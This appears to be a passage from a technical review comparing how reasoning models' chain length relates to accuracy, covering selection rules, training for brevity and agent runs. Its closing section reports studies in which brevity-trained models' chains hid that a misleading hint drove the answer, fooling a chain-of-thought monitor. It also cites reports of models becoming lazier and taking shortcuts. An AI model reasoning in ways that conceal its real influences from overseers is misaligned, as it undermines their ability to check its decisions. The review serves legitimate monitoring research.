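| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 47 | 51 | 63.1 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| R1-32B | 39 | 31 | 42 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 64.6 |
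| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 39 | 39 | 39 | 71.2 | 64.1 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 15 | 20 | 23 | 48.5 | 53.0 | 58.1 |

For the three short-horizon models, the first chain beat the longest on both AIME and GPQA, though DAPO-32B's leads were tiny. R1-32B doesn't clearly belong to either type, since its first chain did better on AIME and its longest did better on GPQA. GPT-OSS-120B showed little difference between short and long chains. Of the six reasoning models, only Qwen3-32B did much worse with short chains than with long ones.

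These results don't support picking the longest chain, which lost to the vote in 25 of 32 comparisons, tied in six and won one, counting the three AIME papers separately. Picking it also saves no computation, because every chain has to finish before the longest can be identified. A model whose long chains are good needs either a vote that includes them or a single chain with a token limit high enough for it to finish.

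### What went wrong with Qwen3-32B

On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-32B's first chain to finish was right on 12 of 30, while the vote was right on 27. On the two 2025 exam papers, the first chain got 6 of 15 each time and the vote got 11 and 13. These gaps are too wide to be sampling noise. The model's chains also varied unusually in length. Averaged over the four test sets, the first finished after 3,500 tokens and the last after 19,300, a ratio of 5.5, compared with 1.9 for QwQ-32B.

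The paper doesn't describe what the very short chains contain, and its totals can't show which explanation is right. The paper suggests that Qwen3-32B needs long reasoning on hard problems and that its short attempts skip necessary work. Another possibility is that a small share of the chains stopped early, with a guess or hardly any working, which would be enough to make choosing the shortest chain much less accurate. Suppose a complete chain is right 85% of the time and 9% of chains stop early with a wrong answer. The chance that none of eight chains stops early is 0.91 to the eighth power, or 47%, so the shortest chain would be right only 40% of the time. The accuracy of a majority vote would barely change.

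Early stops could also produce the long-horizon pattern in the first table. Suppose that out of 100 chains on hard questions, 10 stop early and are wrong, 10 are short but complete, and 80 are long. If complete chains of any length are right 45% of the time, accuracy is 45% for the long chains and 22.5% for the short ones, almost exactly the published figures. On easy questions most complete chains are short, so early stops would lower the short chains' accuracy less.

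Two other results make this explanation more plausible. In the AIME test by Dinardi and colleagues, the shortest of five Qwen3-32B chains scored 92.5%. Those problems were older, but that probably doesn't explain a drop from 92.5% to 40%. The other result is for R1-32B on GPQA Diamond. Agarwal and colleagues measured 62.6% for the first of four chains to finish in *First Finish Search*, whereas the first of eight scored only 52.5% in the later paper. Yet Hassid and colleagues measured 64.7% for the shortest of 20 chains from the same model, slightly above a random chain. If short chains from R1-32B were inherently bad, the shortest of 20 should have scored lower than the first of eight.

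Both papers by Agarwal and colleagues used a commercial provider's interface, which might have delivered some outputs incorrectly. Qwen3-32B can also run with its reasoning mode off, and a few outputs without reasoning would have the same effect. Anyone with the stored chains could check by reading the shortest few dozen. The practical danger to a user is the same whatever the cause, because the rule returns whichever output finishes first.

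### Recommendations by model and budget

Agarwal and colleagues condense their results into a short set of recommendations, which turn out not to depend on how hard the question is:

| Model type | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | first to finish, with many chains | majority vote, with many chains |
| Long-horizon | one chain | majority vote, with many chains |
| No reasoning training | first to finish, with many chains | majority vote, with many chains |

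The advice for large budgets is well supported. With eight chains, the vote matched or beat the first chain on AIME for all eight models, and trailed it on GPQA for only two models, by about a point or less. The advice for long-horizon models on a small budget is also sensible, although the detailed results include no single-chain baseline to test it against.

Starting many chains on a small budget is harder to defend, because the paper's token totals for the first-finish rule seem to leave out the cancelled chains. QwQ-32B's first chain finished after 9,600 tokens on average. Eight chains running until then would generate about 77,000 tokens, but the paper lists a total of 10,400. For Qwen3-32B, eight chains of 3,500 tokens would total 28,000, but the paper lists 3,900. The earlier paper's totals include cancelled chains, and for four chains they are about four times the sequential count,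 as expected.

With the missing tokens counted, the rule uses 77,000 tokens on QwQ-32B, which is about 28% fewer than the 106,000 the vote needs, not 90% fewer. Those 77,000 tokens are enough for nearly six complete chains, and Hassid and colleagues found that the vote overtakes the rule for this model at about four. The paper's statement that more chains give short-horizon models higher accuracy for fewer tokens can therefore hold only for sequential tokens. On a small total token budget, two to four chains make more sense than many.

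GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B-Instruct had tight token limits, listed as 8,000 and 5,000, compared with 32,000 for most of the other models on AIME. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's chains averaged about 4,500 tokens, so many were probably cut off. (The listed limit can't be exact, because the longest of eight chains averaged 5,700 tokens.) Unfinished chains could account for much of the apparent advantage of short chains for this model, 0.51 against 0.20 on hard questions. Among completed chains, the longest solved as many AIME problems as the first to finish. GPT-OSS-120B's long chains did five points better on hard questions even though the limit works against them, so a higher limit might widen that gap.

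### Models without reasoning training

The two papers' results seem to conflict for models without reasoning training. *First Finish Search* reports that the trend reverses for DeepSeek-V3, where the first-finish rule scores lowest, and suggests that the rule suits only models with reasoning training. The later paper reports that shorter chains are always better for DeepSeek-Chat, which is probably a version of the same model.

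Most of the conflict between the two papers disappears when chains are compared only within the same question. With four chains from DeepSeek-V3, the first to finish solved 17 of the 60 AIME problems, the longest 20 and the vote 22. With eight chains from DeepSeek-Chat, the figures were 15, 20 and 23. In both papers, the vote solved the most problems and the first chain the fewest. The later paper's opposite conclusion is based on a comparison that pools chains across questions, where easier questions supply more of the short chains.

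In the earlier paper, Agarwal and colleagues also overstate their case. They write that the vote beat both other rules on every dataset, but it tied with the first-finish rule on both 2025 AIME exams. The first-finish rule trailed on AIME only because of five problems in the 2024 set. Over all 60 AIME problems, the first chain to finish did about as well as a single random chain, but on GPQA Diamond it scored 50.0% against the random chain's 53.3%.

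For Qwen3-235B-Instruct, chain length made no difference to accuracy on AIME. On GPQA, the first chain to finish beat the longest by seven points but beat the vote by only half a point. Fu and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-3 and Codex did slightly better with chains that had more steps. These results give little reason to use the first-finish rule for accuracy with a model without reasoning training. A vote is more accurate than a single chain but uses more compute.

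### Hard multiple-choice questions

A model that usually does better in its shorter chains may not do so on every kind of question. Hassid and colleagues split the GPQA Diamond questions into three equal groups by how often each model answered them correctly. The models got every question in the easiest group right every time. The table gives average chain lengths for the other two groups, in thousands of tokens.

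| Model | Medium: right / wrong | Hard: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 6.2 / 7.8 | 7.1 / 6.9 |
| R1-32B | 6.4 / 7.9 | 8.3 / 7.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.9 / 13.0 | 11.1 / 10.6 |
| R1-670B | 10.9 / 16.0 | 17.9 / 17.9 |

On medium questions, correct chains were clearly shorter than incorrect ones. On hard questions, they were slightly longer for three models and the same length for R1-670B. The differences on hard questions are at most about 6%, which is too small to support choosing long chains, but short chains have no advantage there either. Questions within each group also vary in difficulty, which should make correct chains look shorter, so the true comparison on hard questions may favour long chains slightly more.

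Guessing probably explains part of this. R1-32B answered 62.5% of the questions correctly overall. Since it got all of the easiest third right, it averaged about 44% on the rest and must have scored lower than that on the hardest third. Many of its correct answers there could be lucky guesses, and chains that end in a lucky guess should be about as long as chains that end in an unlucky one. On the competition problems, where guessing almost never works, Hassid and colleagues found that correct chains were shorter than incorrect ones even in the hardest group.

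### Questions the model sometimes gets right

The middle-length peak that He and colleagues reported in September 2026 appeared on partly solvable questions, those a model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They sampled 64 chains per question, and their counts imply that Qwen3-8B had only 23 such questions out of 500 on MATH-500 and 25 out of 1,319 on GSM8K, while Qwen3-1.7B had 36 and 82. The peak is therefore based on a small number of questions, and for these models any length rule could affect only a small part of either test set. Harder tests would presumably have more partly solvable questions. A further check on two small Gemma-4 models and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 gave broadly similar curves, though not for every model and difficulty group.

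Measuring length relative to the average correct chain creates part of the peak. The distortion comes mainly from combining questions. Small samples matter less, because every partly solvable question has at least 17 correct chains out of 64, which makes their average length fairly stable. Suppose wrong chains are two standard deviations longer than correct ones on half the questions and two standard deviations shorter on the other half. Accuracy then falls steadily with length on the first half and rises steadily on the second. On the common scale, however, the correct chains from every question center on zero, while the wrong ones lie on both sides. If half of all chains are correct and lengths are normally distributed, combined accuracy is about 88% at zero and 21% at two standard deviations either way, a sharp peak that doesn't appear on any individual question.

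So the study is good evidence that very short chains are sometimes worse, but not that each question has an ideal middle length. If instead short chains work better on some questions and long ones on others, each question would need its own rule, which would be hard to apply. During training runs, He and colleagues compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of 16 chains for each question. When one half was more accurate, a random eight of the 16 chains showed the same advantage only about 74% of the time, and a random four did so about 51% of the time. Agreement with a new set of chains would probably be even lower, and the comparison also requires an answer key.

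### The longest tenth of chains

Models also differ in how often their unusually long chains are correct. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (*How Much Thinking is Enough?*, 2026) sampled three chains from each model for each of 150 MATH-500 problems, then sorted each model's 450 chains into ten groups by length. The table gives the percentage correct in four of these groups.

| Model | Shortest tenth | Best tenth | Ninth tenth | Longest tenth |
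|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 62.2 | 44.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84.4 | 91.1 | 51.1 | 24.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3 | 100.0 | 68.9 | 84.4 |

Accuracy collapsed in the longest chains from R1 and its small distilled version but fell much less in those from QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The paper suggests that R1 writes long chains when it has trouble solving a problem, whereas the other two routinely add checks and restatements that neither help nor harm. If so, choosing short chains from a model like Qwen3-30B-Thinking would save tokens but do little for accuracy.

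The figures support a weaker conclusion than that. The chains are pooled across problems, so the longest tenth comes mostly from the hardest problems, and three chains per problem are too few to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Each tenth has only 45 chains. Zhai and colleagues call the relationship between length and accuracy essentially flat for the models with a weak length penalty, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy fell by 31 points from its second tenth to its ninth. Its recovery in the last tenth amounts to seven chains.

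The token limit may also have affected the two models differently. The study reports a cap of 8,192 tokens, but the longest tenth of Qwen3-30B-Thinking's chains averaged 8,898 words, which can't fit under it. R1's longest tenth averaged 4,525 words, probably more than 6,000 tokens, so some of those chains may have hit the cap and ended without an answer. That would exaggerate the contrast between the models but not fully explain it, because R1's accuracy had already dropped to 62.2% in its second-longest tenth, where chains averaged 2,580 words.

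In another experiment in the study, Zhai and colleagues cut correct chains off after each step and made the model answer at once. R1 first gave the right answer after an average of 1.6 steps on the easiest problems and 19 on the hardest. For R1-Distill-7B, the averages were 4.5 and 32.3 steps. Even on hard problems, the correct chains contained a lot of text the model didn't need, but a limit that suits easy problems would cut off reasoning on many hard ones too soon.

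### Programming tasks

Most of the evidence from programming either weakly favors short chains or has no bearing on choosing among chains. In the test by Dinardi and colleagues, taking the shortest of five chains changed accuracy by −0.3 to +2.7 points.

The largest collection of repeated attempts concerns CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. In *ConCuR*, Kong, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model write five kernels for each of 18,162 tasks. About 27% of the kernels were correct. They report that shorter chains were more often correct for the same task, but their graphs pool all the tasks, so they don't show the size of any effect within a task. Kernel speed was almost uncorrelated with chain length (−0.047), so a user who wants a fast program, and not just a correct one, would need to run the candidates and time them.

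*SEER* (2025) compares chains for the same problem, but only for two problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. On the harder one, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had a median length of 9,489 tokens in failed attempts and 8,296 in successful ones. The gap was clearer on the easier problem. According to the paper, some long attempts may have failed because they hit the token limit.

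Several studies measure the effect of shortening reasoning, which differs from choosing a short chain. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that cutting 10% to 30% of the reasoning did little harm on standard tasks but significantly lowered success on hard ones. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) found no significant loss on any of its three benchmarks when Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning turned off, answered from only the first half of a stored chain.

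In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), putting programming problems into a longer conversation cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning from 22,837 tokens to 6,222, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 81%. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy also fell by six points. The context may have lowered accuracy in other ways too, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's reasoning is good because it is short.

Longer outputs may also work better with voting than with single answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on mathematics and code. As average output length grew, the accuracy of the most common answer rose more steadily than the average score. This agrees with the advice to vote rather than pick a single chain when a model reasons at length.

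### Agents

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as opening files, editing code and running tests. The length of a run is usually measured in steps. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones for two coding agents. But that comparison pools tasks of different difficulty.

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Across tasks, failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer on average, at 44.0 steps versus 39.6 for failed runs. Successful runs were longer on 63% of those tasks.

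That doesn't mean a given agent should prefer its longer runs. Each agent attempted each task once, so the within-task comparison is between different agents, and stronger agents may take more steps to read the code and test their changes. The study compares runs by the same agent or runs on the same task, but testing a rule for choosing among repeated runs requires several runs by the same agent on the same task.

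*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examines repeated runs on the same coding problem. Accuracy was highest in runs of intermediate cost and then leveled off as the cost rose. If that holds generally, the first run to finish would be a poor choice, and waiting for two or three to finish would be safer.

A run can also be short because the rules of the test ended it early. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), unsuccessful runs were longer on three of four datasets. The exception was BFCL, which ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, so a wrong move shortens the run. The same can happen in a product whose agent stops whenever it asks the user a question or says the job is done.

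Evidence on newer models is scarcer still. *DeployBench* (2026) asked agents built on models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex to get research software running. The first two took about 58 steps per task and did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, which took 44.5. Because this comparison is between different models, it doesn't show whether any one model does better in its shorter runs. No published study appears to test whether the leading commercial models of 2026 do better in their shorter chains on the same question, and results from R1 or QwQ-32B are a weak guide to how these newer models behave.

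### When to stop preferring short chains

The most direct warning against preferring short chains is a ranking test in which the shortest chain is right less often than a random one. The test is worth repeating for several values of *k*, the number of chains sampled. If the accuracy of the first chain to finish falls as *k* rises, choosing the shortest chain is probably hurting accuracy, even if the average right chain is shorter than the average wrong one. R1-32B's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, for example, fell from 62.6% with four chains to 52.5% with eight.

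A user without an answer key can compare the shortest chain with the majority vote. On a sample of questions, the user lets all the chains finish, then counts how often the shortest chain agrees with the vote and how often a randomly chosen chain does. If the shortest agrees much less often, something is wrong with it or with the vote, and reading a few dozen of the disagreements will usually show which. This check would have flagged Qwen3-32B, because the vote solved 51 of the 60 AIME problems and the shortest chain solved 24, so the two must have disagreed on at least 27.

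A cluster of chains much shorter than the rest often consists of refusals, guesses or outputs without reasoning. Rejecting those may be enough to make the rule work again. If the short chains contain real reasoning and are still less accurate, a plain vote is safer, or a single chain when the budget is small. If only the shortest one or two are less accurate, raising *m* to 3 or 5 may be enough.

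An untested preference for shorter chains calls for caution on hard multiple-choice questions, problems that need a long sequence of dependent steps, and agent tasks where careful runs take longer because they include more checking. A rule that worked before needs retesting after a change in model version, provider, reasoning setting or token limit, since any of these can change what the shortest chains contain.

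## Training a model on its own short chains

Choosing the shortest of several chains uses extra tokens on every question. A developer can instead do the extra sampling once, during training, by generating several chains for each of many questions, keeping the shortest, and training the model to write more like them. A single chain from the trained model should then be shorter. The drawback is that training changes how the model reasons on every question, while a selection rule leaves the model unchanged and a user can switch it off.

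### Fine-tuning on short, long and random chains

Hassid and colleagues tested whether short chains make better training material. They took the 1,000 questions used to train s1 and had QwQ-32B write ten chains for each. They built three training sets from these chains, with the shortest, the longest or a random chain for every question. They selected by length alone, so each set probably includes some wrong answers. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on each set, adjusting the models to give the example chains a higher probability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

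| Model | Training chains | Maths average | Tokens (maths) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | shortest | 57.9 | 16,706 | 64.8 |
| | random | 56.3 | 17,729 | 62.5 |
| | longest | 56.0 | 18,094 | 63.7 |
| 7B | shortest | 18.0 | 23,256 | 40.3 |
| | random | 18.2 | 24,686 | 39.1 |
| | longest | 16.8 | 25,586 | 38.5 |

Training the 32B model on the shortest chains instead of random ones raised its mathematics accuracy by 1.6 points and cut token use by 5.8%. Most of the gain came from HMMT, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by half a point. With 20 answers to each of 90 problems, the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points from sampling alone, and variation between training seeds would add to that. Training the 7B model this way saved the same share of tokens but didn't improve its mathematics accuracy.

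The trained models also picked up little of the brevity of their training chains. On the mathematics sets, QwQ-32B's shortest chain in a sample of 20 was 31% shorter than a random one, so the training chains probably differed in length by much more than 5.8%. Hassid and colleagues had worried that short examples might discourage backtracking that a model needs. Their results show no such harm, but the change in length was too small to test for it well.

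### Keeping the shortest correct chain

A developer with an answer key can discard the chains that reach a wrong answer before picking the shortest. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this approach, which it called shortest rejection sampling, for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Kimi among the systems that use long reasoning to improve shorter responses.

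*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) measures what the rule achieves when a model learns from its own chains. The study sampled eight chains from Qwen3-8B for each of about 13,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned the same model on the shortest correct ones. It then added reinforcement learning with a penalty on text written after the first correct answer. If a chain of *L* tokens ends correctly and first states the correct answer at token *L*<sub>first</sub>, it loses

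$$\frac{L - L_{\text{first}}}{L}$$

from its reward. A chain of 8,000 tokens that reaches the answer after 5,000 loses 0.375. A model that corrects an early mistake loses nothing for the correction. The table gives averages over seven test sets in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 69.9 | 8,295 |
| shortest correct chains | 69.7 | 7,536 |
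| penalty only | 68.8 | 6,303 |
| both | 69.0 | 6,344 |

Fine-tuning on the shortest correct chains cut length by 9% and left accuracy almost unchanged. A much simpler edit, removing the summary that reasoning models often write between their reasoning and the final answer, worked just as well. Fine-tuning on chains without that summary gave 70.1% accuracy with 7,475 tokens.

Most of the shortening came from the penalty, and fine-tuning beforehand made little difference to accuracy or length. The paper defends the fine-tuning step with a score that counts only correct answers given within a token limit, averaged over many limits. Adding fine-tuning before the penalty raised this score from 73.2 to 75.5. Under the stated formula, the score can't exceed ordinary accuracy. But the untrained model has a score of 71.6 and an accuracy of 69.9, so the published scores must involve some further adjustment.

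Accuracy fell more in the models whose output shrank more. The two steps together shortened Qwen3-32B's output by 41% and lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points. Qwen3-1.7B's output shrank by 23% and its accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 used 18% fewer tokens and kept its accuracy.

### Selecting by length during reinforcement learning

Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, build the selection into reinforcement learning itself. Their method, GFPO, changes GRPO in one respect. It samples *G* chains for a question, keeps the *k* shortest whether they are right or wrong, and lets only those affect the model. If *S* is the set of kept chains, the advantage of chain *i* is

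$$A_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{R_i - \text{mean}_S(R)}{\text{std}_S(R)} & \text{if } i \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier example of eight chains, the answers from shortest to longest were A, B, B, C, C, C, C and A. Suppose C is correct. With *k* = 4, the method keeps one right chain, which gets an advantage of +1.73, and three wrong ones, which get −0.58 each. The three longer right chains have no effect. With *k* = 3, every kept chain is wrong, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even though half of its eight chains were right.

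Shrivastava and colleagues trained Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, for 100 steps on mathematics problems. They compared it with a version trained by ordinary GRPO on eight chains per question. The table gives averages over five test sets, with token counts in thousands.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 69.2 | 9.5 |
| GRPO, all 8 chains | 72.1 | 13.0 |
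| shortest 6 of 8 | 72.7 | 12.9 |
| shortest 8 of 16 | 73.4 | 12.0 |
| shortest 4 of 16 | 72.0 | 11.5 |
| shortest 4 of 24 | 72.3 | 11.0 |
| best 8 of 16 by reward per token | 71.7 | 10.2 |

The paper's headline claim is that the method removes 46% to 71% of the length that GRPO added to the model's chains. Keeping the shortest 4 of 24 chains reduced average length by about 15%, and every version still wrote longer chains than the model did before reinforcement learning. The reduction depended mainly on the share of chains kept. Dropping two out of eight did almost nothing, so a developer has to sample two or three times as many chains during training. Ranking by reward per token shortened chains the most, probably because it keeps some long wrong chains and so trains the model directly against them.

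Shrivastava and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in accuracy from GRPO. All nine versions they tried scored higher than GRPO on GPQA Diamond but roughly 2 to 4 points lower on AIME 2025. With only 30 problems in the AIME test, a real loss of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

### Penalizing length in the reward

A developer can also keep every chain and give the long ones a lower reward. Kimi k1.5 used a rule of this kind as well. As Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, each chain gets a length score based on the shortest and longest chains for the same question:

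$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

A correct chain gets a reward of 1 + *βλ<sub>i</sub>*, where *β* sets the strength of the length term. A wrong chain gets *βλ<sub>i</sub>* if that is negative and 0 otherwise, so it never gets a bonus for being short. If the chains for a question run from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, a correct chain gains 0.5*β* at 2,000 tokens and loses 0.5*β* at 8,000. As long as *β* is below 2, every correct chain gets a higher reward than every wrong one.

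Selection doesn't require choosing *β*, though *k* and *G* play a similar role. It also controls padding less precisely, because it gives the model no signal about text beyond the length of the longest kept chain. Selection can be combined with a length penalty. Shrivastava and colleagues applied their filter on top of a reward that already penalized long correct answers, because that penalty alone had not stopped the chains from growing.

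*Correct, Concise and Complete* compared the two approaches on Qwen3-8B, using its score for correct answers within a token limit:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.7 | 75.8 | 69.4 |
| shortest correct chains | 87.9 | 76.9 | 68.7 |
| penalty relative to other chains | 91.9 | 61.0 | 58.3 |

The penalty did best on the easy set and badly on the two hard ones. Since the score favors short answers, the 15-point drop on AIME suggests that the model had lost much of its ability to solve those problems. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct chains helped less on the easy set and did less harm on the hard ones.

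Several newer methods try to penalize only unnecessary length. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) penalizes length only on problems that the model has mastered and has already solved with a shorter response. It reports responses 20% to 40% shorter with comparable or better accuracy. *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) waits until training accuracy is improving steadily, then penalizes only chains much longer than the shortest correct one. Its responses to mathematics problems were 33% shorter on average over training, with no loss of performance.

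*ExpThink* (2026) uses the shortest correct chain the model has produced so far for each question as a target. After about 55 training steps, these record chains averaged around 1,000 tokens, while typical responses were still about 6,300. The paper treats this gap as proof that the model could be much briefer. But each question's record can only get shorter as sampling continues, and an unusually short correct chain may be due more to luck than to the model's ability.

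### Easy questions, lucky guesses and lost checks

Keeping only correct chains biases the training set towards easy questions, which need little work. If a model solves a question half the time, eight sampled chains will almost certainly include a correct one. If it solves the question 5% of the time, the chance is only 34%, so the question usually drops out. GFPO can also lose hard questions when every correct chain is too long to be kept.

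Shrivastava and colleagues address this with a version that keeps more chains on hard questions. It estimates difficulty from the average reward, then keeps the shortest 4 of 16 chains on easy questions, 6 on medium ones and 8 on the harder half. On the hardest quarter of AIME 2025, it scored 27.0%, compared with 26.6% for GRPO, and removed 60% of the extra length. That quarter contains only seven or eight problems, so the result is encouraging but very uncertain.

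Selecting the shortest correct chain also favors lucky guesses. Suppose that on a multiple-choice question with four options, 10% of a model's chains are quick guesses, which are right a quarter of the time. The other chains are longer and right 60% of the time. Lucky guesses make up about 4% of all correct chains. But if a developer samples eight chains and keeps the shortest correct one, that chain will be a lucky guess about 18% of the time. The risk is lower for competition problems with numerical answers.

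Fine-tuning only on successes leaves out the failed guesses, so the model gets no evidence that guessing usually fails. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares this kind of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in a controlled setting, where the fine-tuned model accumulated many more invalid shortcuts. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so it discourages habits that are common in them, even if those habits sometimes succeed. By the same reasoning, GFPO should be safer than fine-tuning on the shortest correct chains, since it keeps short chains that are wrong.

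The most worrying result is that accuracy fell under a length penalty meant to spare hard questions. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains on graduate-level science questions. Their penalty applied only when all eight sampled answers to a question were correct, and only to responses longer than the median. After 200 steps, the median chain on those questions had fallen from 681 tokens to 230. Accuracy fell from 50.4% to 44.3% on GPQA Diamond without the answer choices, and from 77.9% to 58.8% on 60 AIME problems.

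Performance fell by 19 points, which is more than the slight effect Anwar and colleagues describe. The model had learned to be brief on problems it always got right, and it carried that brevity over to problems where it needed to work longer. A length penalty applied only to easy questions therefore affects harder ones too. Gentler training may avoid the problem, since cutting the median chain length by two thirds is extreme.

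*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate reasoning length under several methods of length control. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a LessWrong post, reports that after training with a length penalty, Qwen3-4B became lazier, took more shortcuts, and refused more often on tasks involving fraud or deception, but showed no critically bad side effects.

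### What a shorter chain tells an overseer

People and monitoring programs also read reasoning chains to learn how a model reached its answer, and training for brevity could remove the sentences they rely on. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained each model on competition mathematics in three ways: with Kimi's relative penalty, with a hard cutoff and unfinished chains marked wrong, and with a method that teaches the model to follow a token target in the prompt. All three control length through the reward or a cutoff, so the results apply only indirectly to fine-tuning on selected chains.

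One test measured how well a monitor that reads only the chain can tell that something improper influenced the answer. The score, taken from *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025), runs from 0 to 1 and combines catching real influences with avoiding false alarms. When the influence was the user's own opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with chains up to 70% shorter. One sentence about the user's views is enough to reveal the influence, and the short chains still included it.

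The results were less reassuring on medical questions, to which Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favor a particular wrong option. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with a target of 512 tokens, all three fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. When Qwen3-8B followed the hint, 40% of the time the monitor wrongly judged that it had ignored the hint, compared with 6% before training. In those cases, the chain presented a clinical argument for the wrong option.

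The same trained models lost less when the prompt allowed 3,000 tokens. Much of the damage therefore came from demanding a very short chain at inference, not from the training alone. The loss also correlated more closely with how much a chain had shrunk from the model's usual length than with its token count.

Another test measured how well a chain helps other models predict what the model will do in a similar case, such as a patient with slightly different test results. If the predictors are right with probability *a*<sub>0</sub> without the chain and *a*<sub>1</sub> with it, the score is

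$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

A chain that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 33%. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training. The token-target method shortened Olmo3-7B's chains by about 70%, and the model's score dropped from 38% to about 21%. But Qwen3-8B's score rose from 30% to 33% under Kimi's penalty, which shortened its chains by 65%.

The declines came mainly from less consistent answers. On one set of diabetes cases, Olmo3-7B's answers almost always followed the patient's glucose level before training. After training, glucose was still given as the main factor in its chains, but its answers no longer followed it reliably. An overseer who read such a chain in full could still predict the model's next decision badly.

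Anwar and colleagues measured completeness more directly by having a judge model rate each chain from 0 to 4 on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained the reasoning needed for the answer. As GPT-OSS-120B's chains got shorter, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA Diamond and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME. Further training that rewarded the model for chains that were informative about the output recovered 56% of the loss on GPQA Diamond and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

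Choosing a short chain while using a model can't teach the model to leave things out. The chosen chain may still explain less than a longer one, and the first-finish rule stops the other chains before they reach an answer. An overseer who needs fuller explanations can let some of those chains finish, but a developer who has trained the model for brevity has to return to the original weights or retrain it.
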